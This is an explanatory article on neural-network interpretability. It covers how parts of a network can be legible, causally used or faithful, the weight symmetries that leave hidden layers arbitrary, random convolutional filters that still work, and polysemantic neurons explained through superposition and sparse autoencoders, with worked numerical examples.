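# Neural networks that work well with parts people cannot interpret

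## What it means for a part of a network to be uninterpretable

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its developers choose the training procedure, but they almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Interpretability research tries to work out those mechanisms by examining the network's parts.

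People call a part of a network uninterpretable when they examine it and cannot make sense of it. For example, a network may classify images correctly while one of its filters looks like static, or solve a problem after writing a page of text that no reader can follow. The word covers different situations, because a part that does nothing can look exactly like one that holds a familiar quantity in an unfamiliar form.

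### The parts of a network

A small network might calculate the bill for a basket of apples and pears. Its input x is a pair of numbers, the count of each fruit. A *neuron* multiplies each incoming number by a *weight* and adds up the results, usually along with a constant, which is omitted here. Most neurons then apply a *nonlinearity* to the sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. Neurons that work side by side on the same input form a *layer*, and a layer is *hidden* if its activations go to further layers and not directly to the user.

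Image networks also use *convolutional filters*. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, which the network slides across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the results. If the weights are positive down the left side and negative down the right, the sum is large wherever a vertical line separates a bright area on the left from a darker one on the right. A person can see from the weights that this filter detects edges.

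A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks process each position separately. A transformer's "neurons" are usually the hidden units of its MLPs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. Each block adds its result to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream.

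Many current models write at length before they answer. These *intermediate tokens*, also called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, are a working part of the model, just as a hidden layer is, because the model reads each one back in to compute the next. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the written text is a transformer's only route from later layers back to earlier ones, so any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through it. The term *component* covers everything between input and output, including filters, neurons, a layer's activations and intermediate tokens.

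### Four properties that come apart

A component is *legible* if a person can read a meaning in it. An English sentence in a trace is legible, and so is a filter that detects edges. A component is *causally used* if changing or removing it changes the output. Researchers often test this by *ablation*, which means setting the component to zero and checking how the output changes. A neuron that fires only for pictures of cats is legible, but it is not causally used if its outgoing weights are all zero.

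Reasoning text gives less contrived examples. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took a model's solution to a competition geometry problem, had the model finish it many times from each step, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Two similarly worded steps had different effects. One raises the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and it left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged. The other raises the possibility of an error in the coordinates of point A, and it exposed a sign error and increased the chance from about 52% to about 94%. A step that adds nothing on this measure may be unused, or it may be redundant because the model would have reached the answer anyway. The wording gave little indication of which step mattered. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text,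 the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best accuracy possible given the noise in the measurements.

Use without legibility also occurs, as with a frozen random filter, whose weights nobody trained but whose output later layers can exploit.

A trace is *valid* if every step is correct under the rules of the task or algorithm. A component is *faithful* if the meaning a person reads in it matches what the network computed. Suppose a model has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 and, when asked, writes out a correct long multiplication before giving the answer. The trace is legible and valid, but it is unfaithful as an account of where 408 came from. A trace with an error in the third line that the model then carries through to a wrong answer is invalid but may be entirely faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also treats validity and faithfulness as separate requirements.

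Other authors define these terms differently, which causes a fair amount of confusion. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) summarises a scheme by Barez and colleagues that defines faithfulness by procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness, so the term includes something close to validity and causal use. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) measures faithfulness by how far a model uses its written reasoning, so gibberish could pass the test if the answer depended on it. The narrower sense, a match between reading and computation, is the one that matters to someone who wants to treat a component as an explanation.

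Faithfulness is also the hardest to establish. A program can often check validity, and ablation can show use, but establishing faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of what the network did. One popular tool is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes find correlations. A successful probe shows that the quantity is available in the activations, but the network may never use it.

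### Why training leaves the parts open

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

The fruit network shows how much room this leaves. Suppose it has two hidden neurons and no nonlinearity. W1 is the table of weights into the hidden layer, W2 holds the weights from there to the output, and the bill is y = W2 W1 x. Now pick any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect some other matrix A⁻¹ undoes. Since A⁻¹A changes nothing, it can go in the middle:

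y = W2 W1 x = (W2 A⁻¹)(A W1) x

The right-hand side is a different network, with hidden weights A W1 and output weights W2 A⁻¹, and it gives the same answer to every question. Let W1 be the identity, so that the hidden neurons simply copy the two inputs, and let the prices be W2 = [3, 5]. Take A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. For a basket of one apple and two pears:

| | Original | Rewritten |
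|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[2, 1], [1, 1]] |
| Output weights | [3, 5] | [−2, 7] |
| Hidden values for x = (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Output | 3·1 + 5·2 = 13 | −2·4 + 7·3 = 13 |

In the original network, the first hidden neuron counts apples, and its outgoing weight is the price of an apple. In the rewritten network, the first neuron holds twice the number of apples plus the number of pears, and its outgoing weight is minus two. Nobody would design a till this way, but the rewritten network still calculates every bill correctly.

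Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this rewriting as the basic symmetry of linear networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, took it to an extreme with two-layer linear networks that place items in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution in which the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

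Braun and colleagues also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights narrows the choice of solution, because it forces the hidden layer to reflect the task. Requiring low error on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not narrow it. Even with robustness to weight noise, the solution is fixed only up to rotation, so the similarities between the hidden representations of different inputs become meaningful, but the role of any single neuron stays arbitrary.

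Developers often add a term to the loss that favors small weights, but this would not bring back the tidy fruit network either. The squared weights of the tidy network sum to 36, compared with 60 for the rewritten one, but the minimum is about 11.7. In the network that reaches this minimum, every active hidden neuron holds a multiple of the final bill, so none represents apples or pears separately.

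### What a nonlinearity rules out

The argument so far depends on the hidden layer being linear. If each hidden neuron has a ReLU, the two networks no longer always give the same output. Consider a customer who buys one apple and returns two pears, so that x = (1, −2). The original network has hidden values (1, −2), which ReLU turns into (1, 0), and the output is 3. The rewritten network has hidden values (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and the output is 0. The outputs differ because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before ReLU gives a different result from mixing them after it.

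Two kinds of weight change leave the output of every ReLU network the same. The first is reordering, which swaps two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) derives this from the fact that any nonlinearity applied element by element gives the same result whether the elements are shuffled before or after. The second is positive rescaling. For example, doubling the apple neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5 doesn't change the bill. Rescaling works for functions like ReLU but, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), not for other common nonlinearities such as the sigmoid and tanh.

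Neither change mixes neurons together. An apple neuron may move down the list or count in half-apples, but it still counts apples. So the rewriting argument is no reason to think that single neurons in a layer with a nonlinearity are meaningless. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the neuron directions in such a layer a privileged basis, and says that this encourages meaningful features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

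Particular ReLU networks have more freedom than the general rule allows. A neuron that never fires can take many different weights without changing the network's output, which is one of the "hidden symmetries" that Zhao and colleagues describe. Spare neurons add much more freedom. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) added neurons whose outputs are unused, duplicated neurons and rescaled the copies to build ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function, although their patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Transformers also have stretches with no element-wise nonlinearity. Inside an attention head, the numbers that determine which positions to attend to can be transformed as freely as those in the fruit network. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the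 same holds for the residual stream in an idealised class of networks.

An optimiser that updates weights one coordinate at a time could still favour some versions of a network over others with the same loss. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 language models. They paired each unit of one model with its best match in another, using the responses of both to 627 sentences, and then rotated one model's coordinates at random, which preserves all distances between sentences. If the coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference. The average correlation between matched units fell from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that appeared in all 12 comparisons. The original coordinates still fell well short of the best alignment that some rotation could reach, so they seem to carry a little meaning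 of their own, but much less than they could.

### The same freedom in reasoning text

Reasoning models get much of their skill from *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in detail. An early version of the model, named R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program checked the final answers and gave some credit for placing the reasoning between the right tags. No reward depended on what the reasoning contained. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and all 16 use the tags correctly, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. That score applies to the whole attempt, including any mistakes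 and digressions. Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Korbak and colleagues compare traces under this regime to activations because training shapes the traces only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. If two ways of writing the intermediate tokens lead to correct answers equally often, they receive the same average reward, just as the two fruit networks have the same loss.

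The parallel is less exact than the algebra, because a model starts reinforcement learning after training on a vast amount of human text. Korbak and colleagues expect this earlier training to keep the model's traces close to ordinary language by default. DeepSeek's procedure also included a mild penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but the developers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model. In the experiments in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, training for correctness alone produced the least legible traces of the methods compared, but their legibility score was only 2.1 points below the baseline. Reasoning text is therefore readable largely because of pretraining, and the reward for correct answers does nothing to keep it readable.

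### Two mistaken inferences

Being able to read part of a network doesn't show that the network uses that part, or that the part faithfully reflects how the network works. Either claim needs other evidence. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) think that people usually dip into the pages of a reasoning trace, find phrases that a person solving the problem might use, and assume that the whole trace is sound. The paper cites maze-solving models that stayed accurate after training on traces swapped in from other mazes.

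A part that nobody can read can still have meaning and contribute to the network's output. In the rewritten fruit network, the hidden values (4, 3) look unrelated to a basket of one apple and two pears, but multiplying them by A⁻¹ gives the fruit counts, (1, 2).

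## Random and random-looking filters in image networks

Convolutional filters are the easiest part of an image network to look at. A first-layer filter takes the red, green and blue values of the pixels as input, so its weights can be displayed as a small colour picture. In most trained networks, people can interpret these pictures. In others, some or all of the filters look like static, but the networks still work well.

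### What first-layer filters usually look like

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) described two kinds of first-layer filter that appear in almost every network trained on photographs: blobs of colour and Gabor filters. Gabor filters are short bands of light and dark stripes that respond strongly to an edge or line at one angle. Both kinds are so common that developers who see a different first layer suspect badly chosen training settings or a software bug. A person can tell at a glance what these filters respond to, so the first layer is often among the easiest parts of a network to interpret.

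In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found good evidence against the obvious explanation, that a network has to find edges and colours before it can recognise objects. They cut the training images into small patches and computed the patches' principal components, the basic patterns that make them up. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 of these, running from smooth shading, which varies a lot between patches, to fine checks, which vary little. The *energy profile* of a layer records how strongly its filters respond, on average, to each pattern. Trained networks responded most to patterns of intermediate fineness. In VGG11, a standard image network, the trained profiles from different random starting weights correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with each other, and close to zero with the profile before training.

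Chowers and Weiss then trained the network on random labels, which left it no real categories to recognise. It ended up with nearly the same profile, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 depending on the dataset. They also gave VGG networks a random first layer and froze it while training the other layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the deeper networks were almost exactly as accurate with the frozen layer as with a trained one. The deeper networks therefore don't need edge filters to be accurate on this task, and training produces the energy profile of edge filters even when the profile serves no purpose.

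The explanation that Chowers and Weiss offer comes from a simplified network with one linear convolutional layer. Let λ be the strength of a pattern in the training patches, η the size of each training step and t the number of steps. Assume that the labels have no correlation with individual patterns, which is nearly true of CIFAR-10 and of a ten-class sample from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Then the layer's response to the pattern is proportional to

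(1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ

plus a small contribution from the starting weights. The labels do not appear in the formula. Early in training the numerator is roughly tηλ², so the response grows with λ and is largest for smooth patterns. After very long training the numerator approaches 1 and the response becomes 1/λ, which is largest for fine ones. Training normally stops somewhere between, with the peak in the middle. Once Chowers and Weiss had fitted the number of steps, the formula's profile had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those of real networks. They also sorted CIFAR-10 into ten new classes according to how much of one pattern each image contained. The labels then did correlate with a pattern, and the resemblance between training on true labels and training on random ones disappeared.

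The theory's formula accounts for the level of detail that the layer responds to, but not for why single filters come out as clean edges, because replacing a set of filters with rotated mixtures of themselves doesn't change the energy profile.

### Early experiments with random filters

Random filters had puzzled researchers for years before this. Jarrett and colleagues reported in 2009 that small networks with random filters could classify images almost as well as networks with learned ones. Yosinski and colleagues note that these networks had only two or three layers and were tested on a small dataset, Caltech-101. The networks also included *pooling*, which replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with a single number, such as their maximum.

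In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues explained why random filters can work. Convolution followed by pooling can be selective for certain spatial frequencies and insensitive to a pattern's position in the image, even if the weights are random. Sliding one filter across the whole image and pooling the results makes the response insensitive to position. The filter is selective because a random grid of weights nearly always contains more of some frequencies than of others. It responds most strongly to a regular wave at its strongest frequency, as does a filter designed as a wave. A filter that looks like static can therefore still respond selectively. Saxe and colleagues concluded that a surprising fraction of the performance of some leading methods of the time came from the architecture alone.

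The result did not carry over easily to larger networks. Yosinski and colleagues fixed the first n layers of an eight-layer network at random values and trained the rest on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly with one and then two random layers, and it was near chance with three or more. They noted that their network used a different nonlinearity and different layer sizes from Jarrett's, and that the version with three random layers failed to converge, which better training settings might have fixed. They also suspected that Jarrett's fully trained networks had overfitted the small dataset, which would have made the random filters look better by comparison.

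Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, later ran a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, choosing the best filter sizes and layer widths for each case:

| Convolutional layers | Random filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% |

A single random layer reduces performance very little. The third random layer adds almost nothing, while the third learned layer adds six points. In these networks and in Yosinski's, each random layer after the first receives the output of another random layer, with almost nothing trained in between.

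### How a learned layer makes use of random filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, put learned layers between the random ones. They took standard image networks, froze every *spatial* filter (any filter larger than 1×1) at its random starting value, and trained everything else, including the 1×1 convolutions. At each position, a 1×1 convolution outputs weighted sums of the values in the *channels*, where a channel is the map of outputs from one filter in the previous layer.

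On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide-ResNet-50x2 and MobileNet v2 lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with normal training, averaged over four runs. All the other networks, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, lost at least 16. On ImageNet, Gavrikov and Keuper ran each network once. ResNet-18 lost 35.34 points, and the rest, including ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, lost between 3.21 and 8.19.

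The networks that lost little have a learned 1×1 convolution after each spatial one, and the networks that lost a lot don't. A small example shows why this matters. Take filters with three weights in a row instead of nine in a square. The filter (1, 0, −1) detects edges. None of the following three filters looks like it:

r₁ = (1, 2, −1), r₂ = (3, 1, 2), r₃ = (2, −3, 3)

But 2r₁ − r₂ + r₃ = (1, 0, −1), which is the edge detector. For the pixels (9, 5, 1), the three filters give 18, 34 and 6, and 2·18 − 34 + 6 = 8, the same value the edge detector gives. A 1×1 convolution computes weighted sums of this kind, so it only has to learn the coefficients 2, −1 and 1.

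The same works for a 3×3 filter on a single channel, which has nine numbers. Write nine random filters as the rows of a 9×9 matrix M. Mixing them with coefficients a produces the filter aM, so the 1×1 layer produces a target filter f when a = f M⁻¹. The inverse exists unless one of the nine filters is an exact mixture of the others. This has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous range, so nine random filters can almost surely produce any 3×3 filter. The algebra is the same as in the rewritten fruit network, but here the first set of weights is random and fixed, and training finds the second set to match.

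In a real network the argument holds only approximately, partly because most filters read many channels. A 3×3 filter that reads 64 channels has 9 × 64 = 576 numbers, so mixing 64 random filters can produce only filters in a 64-dimensional subspace of a 576-dimensional space. The limit is less severe in first layers, because a photograph has only three channels. The first layer of a standard VGG network has 64 filters of 27 numbers each, so mixing even random ones can produce every possible filter. The first layer of Yosinski's network had 96 filters, but each was 11×11 and had 363 numbers, so there were too few to do the same. This may partly explain why a random first layer did no harm in Chowers and Weiss's deeper networks but reduced accuracy in Yosinski's.

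A nonlinearity and a normalisation step usually sit between the spatial layer and the 1×1 layer, which also complicates the mixing. Suppose the three small filters pass through a ReLU before the mixing, and the pixels are (1, 9, 1), a thin bright line. The edge detector should give 1 − 1 = 0. The filters give 18, 14 and −22, ReLU turns the last into 0, and the mixture comes to 2·18 − 14 + 0 = 22, so the line registers as a strong edge. No other coefficients fix this, because only 2, −1 and 1 reproduce the edge detector when all three outputs are positive. Training can still find coefficients that suit the task with the ReLU in place, and the small losses on CIFAR-10 suggest that it usually does.

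Gavrikov and Keuper tested the mechanism without this interference. They replaced each spatial layer with a larger set of spatial filters followed immediately by a learned 1×1 layer, with nothing in between. Then they varied the number of spatial filters for each output channel. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18:

| Spatial filters per output channel | Frozen at random | Trained |
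|---|---|---|
| Original network, no added 1×1 layers | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |
| 128 | 72.31% | ran out of memory |

Adding the 1×1 layers, without extra random filters, recovered more than 23 points. With 64 filters per output, the frozen network came within 0.14 points of the original network, in which all weights were trained.

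Gavrikov and Keuper write that the frozen network can express every filter the ordinary one can, but only as the number of combinations approaches infinity. In a layer with c inputs and c outputs, however, nine random filters per output are enough, because 9c random filters span the 9c-dimensional space of possible filters. On CIFAR-10, the frozen network overtook the ordinary one only at 128 random filters per output. The gains beyond nine cannot come from new filters becoming possible, so the extra random filters probably make good filters easier to reach in training.

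The frozen network's advantage at 128 is small. It scored 91.89% on CIFAR-10 against 91.60% for the trained network, and 61.31% against 60.84% on CIFAR-100. Scores varied between runs by about as much as these differences. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the advantage to less overfitting, since random filters cannot all collapse into a few repeated patterns as trained ones tend to. The evidence that enough frozen filters can match trained ones is much stronger than the evidence that they do better.

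Because there is nothing between the two layers, anyone can multiply them together to get the filter that the network effectively applies. Gavrikov and Keuper found that in the first layer, these combined filters were close to random noise when there were few frozen filters to mix. As the number of frozen filters grew, the diversity of the combined filters fell to slightly below that of ordinary trained filters. Someone who inspects only the frozen weights sees noise, not the combined filters.

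The combined 9×9 filters were blurrier than the learned ones, because learned filters vary mostly near the centre and mixtures of random filters vary equally everywhere. The gap in accuracy between frozen and trained filters grew with filter size, but adding more random filters narrowed it.

### Trained filters that still look random

A filter can also look random after training. Karimi, Warfield and Gholipour (2020), in *Critical Assessment of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline organs and lesions in three-dimensional CT and MRI scans. Each network has an encoder, which extracts features from the scan, and a decoder, which turns them into an outline. Training hardly changed the shapes of the filters, and it typically changed a filter's norm, meaning its overall size, by less than 25%. Limited data was a possible cause, so they trained one network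 on ten datasets with more than 1,200 scans in total, but its filters also changed little.

These filters produced encoder feature maps that showed recognisable edges and anatomical structure. Karimi and colleagues explain this with Saxe's result that random filters respond selectively to certain frequencies. The activations were more useful than the weights for interpreting the network.

Karimi and colleagues then froze all 33 convolutional layers of the encoder at their random starting values and trained only the 18 layers of the decoder. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is a perfect match.

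| Task | Trained encoder | Frozen random encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Liver, CT | 0.967 | 0.940 |
| Fetal cortical plate, MRI | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| Brain lesions, MRI | 0.678 | 0.670 |

The medical network works surprisingly well with a stack of 33 random layers, given that three were enough to ruin Yosinski's network. But the tasks are very different, and the medical network has many extra connections between layers, which probably preserve information that a plain stack would lose.

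Karimi and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy with a frozen encoder as small, and in absolute terms it is. For the liver, however, the shortfall from a perfect score nearly doubled, from 0.033 to 0.060. Training the encoder therefore improved accuracy, even though its filters still looked random and much as they had before. Changes too slight to notice in any one filter can add up over 33 layers.

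Some random-looking filters contribute nothing. Gavrikov and Keuper cite their earlier survey, in which most of the trained 3×3 filters they collected appeared either random or defunct. They also cite experiments by other researchers who reset entire layers of trained networks to their starting values without much loss of accuracy. A filter's appearance doesn't show whether it contributes. Ablating the filter can help determine this, as can freezing or resetting a layer and measuring how much performance the network loses.

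### Features that were readable at a smaller scale

The filters described so far are hard to interpret because their meaning, if there is any, lies in their combinations or outputs. A study of vision transformers found that people had simply been looking in the wrong place. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

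In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined every layer of three vision transformers. Single neurons in these networks often respond to several unrelated things (they are *polysemantic*), so the researchers used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations using a few *features* from a large set. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total.

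The usual way to interpret a feature in an image network is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This often failed for features in early layers. Kim and colleagues explain that many of these features are active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole images appear to have nothing in common. When they displayed the most active patches instead, the early features were consistently readable. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lines up with the patch grid rather than falling across several patches, which would be hard to tell from whole images.

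To guard against their own bias, Kim and colleagues ran a blind test. They mixed displays of features with displays of raw neurons, 640 per layer, and rated each one as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. They also had 16 students with no background in the field do the same. Both groups rated features well above neurons at every layer. Scores were higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where some features represent things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. Raters could work these out only with considerable effort, so a low score partly reflects how long people were willing to look.

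The ratings measure how clearly raters see a common theme in the patches that activate a feature most. They don't measure what the feature responds to more weakly, or what the rest of the network does with it. Kim and colleagues also allowed the autoencoder that produced the features to leave up to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

Kim and colleagues did test whether the network used the features they had labeled, but only for seven features in one of the later layers. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the network had learned to use graffiti as evidence of a freight car. They ablated a feature that they interpreted as graffiti, and did the same for misleading features in six other classes. They then measured how well the network distinguished images of the real object from images containing only the misleading cue, on a scale where 0.5 is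 chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall ImageNet accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%. Removing these features would probably not have reduced the network's reliance on those cues if the labels had been badly wrong.

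## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders because single neurons in vision transformers are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Researchers have reported such neurons in image and language models for about a decade. The best-known one, in Google's image classifier Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes it in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, which are the messages a browser sends to a web server.

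Someone who sees the Inception neuron fire cannot tell from that neuron alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car. The network can usually distinguish the two because later layers combine this neuron's output with that of others. A polysemantic neuron can therefore be useful to the network even though it is a poor unit for explaining how the network works.

### Two early tests of single neurons

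In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how many neurons match concepts that people have names for. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had labelled areas with nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. They treated each channel in a convolutional layer as one unit and marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the marked and labelled areas exceeded 4% of the total area the two covered. This threshold is lenient, so some "detectors" match their concept only loosely.

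They then took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, trained here to recognise scenes. They replaced the layer's activations f with random mixtures r = Qf, where Q is a random rotation. The network gives exactly the same answers as before if the next layer first undoes the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by about 80%.

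The unchanged accuracy follows from the same algebra as the rewritten fruit network, but it took an experiment to show that the number of detectors would fall. If the original units had been arbitrary mixtures, another random mixture would have matched about as many concepts. Training had therefore lined up many units with concepts that people recognise, as one might expect in a layer where ReLU acts on each unit separately.

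Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether the readable units are also the important ones, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They scored each unit for class selectivity:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They ablated units one at a time in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, and recorded how much accuracy each network lost.

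Selective units mattered no more than the rest. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only about 0.1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was about −0.4, so more selective units tended to matter less, although early layers accounted for most of this correlation.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes, though. A network that could no longer recognize one class out of 1,000 would lose only 0.1 percentage points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations and measured accuracy on each class separately. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much ablating it reduces overall accuracy. But ablating a single unit could substantially reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity helped predict which units mattered to a given class. The readable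 units therefore did contribute what their labels suggested, but only to a small part of the task.

### How a network could store more features than it has neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network may benefit from representing more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations, instead of its own neuron, and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*.

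The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the strengths of the features, each either 0 or 1. Give the features three directions of length one, at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃, which is just two numbers. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, meaning that it multiplies the matching entries and adds them. A direction's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. The reading for feature 1 is therefore x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. The unwanted terms are called interference, and a ReLU removes them if only one feature is active:

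| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature the reading is perfect. With two, both come out at half strength, and with three the features cancel and everything is lost. How much this costs depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), for a squared error of 0.5, and all three with probability p³, for a squared error of 3. The expected error is

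3p²(1 − p) · 0.5 + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and drop feature 3. That network is wrong by 1 whenever feature 3 is active, so its expected error is p. If each feature is active 1% of the time, superposition has an error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for dropping a feature. If each is active half the time, superposition is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5. Many things it might be useful for a network to represent are rare. Most sentences mention neither Korean grammar nor HTTP requests, and very few mention both.

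Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to compress five features of decreasing importance into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

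In the three-feature example, the first neuron holds x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ and the second holds 0.87(x₂ − x₃). The first neuron therefore responds to all three features, even if they are unrelated. The example shows that superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but not that it produced the ones in Inception v1 or in language models.

### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, the right units to study are the directions and not the neurons. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find them. It turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths, a = ReLU(Eh + b), and then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Da + c. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

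‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The three-feature example shows why the second term helps. When only feature 2 is active, h is (−0.5, 0.87). Describing h by its neurons takes two numbers, whose absolute values add up to 1.37. An autoencoder that has d₂ among its columns needs only one number, 1. The penalty therefore favours the original directions, even though the autoencoder is not given them in training.

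The penalty also distorts the result. With λ = 0.1, the best strength for feature 2 is the a that minimises (1 − a)² + 0.1a, which is 0.95 instead of 1. Features that occur together cause further errors. Unless a₁ is 1 for every input, no encoder weights make it 1 both when feature 1 occurs alone and when either of the others occurs with it.

Sparse autoencoders still gave readable results in real models. Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model and split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65%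 of the variation in the activations.

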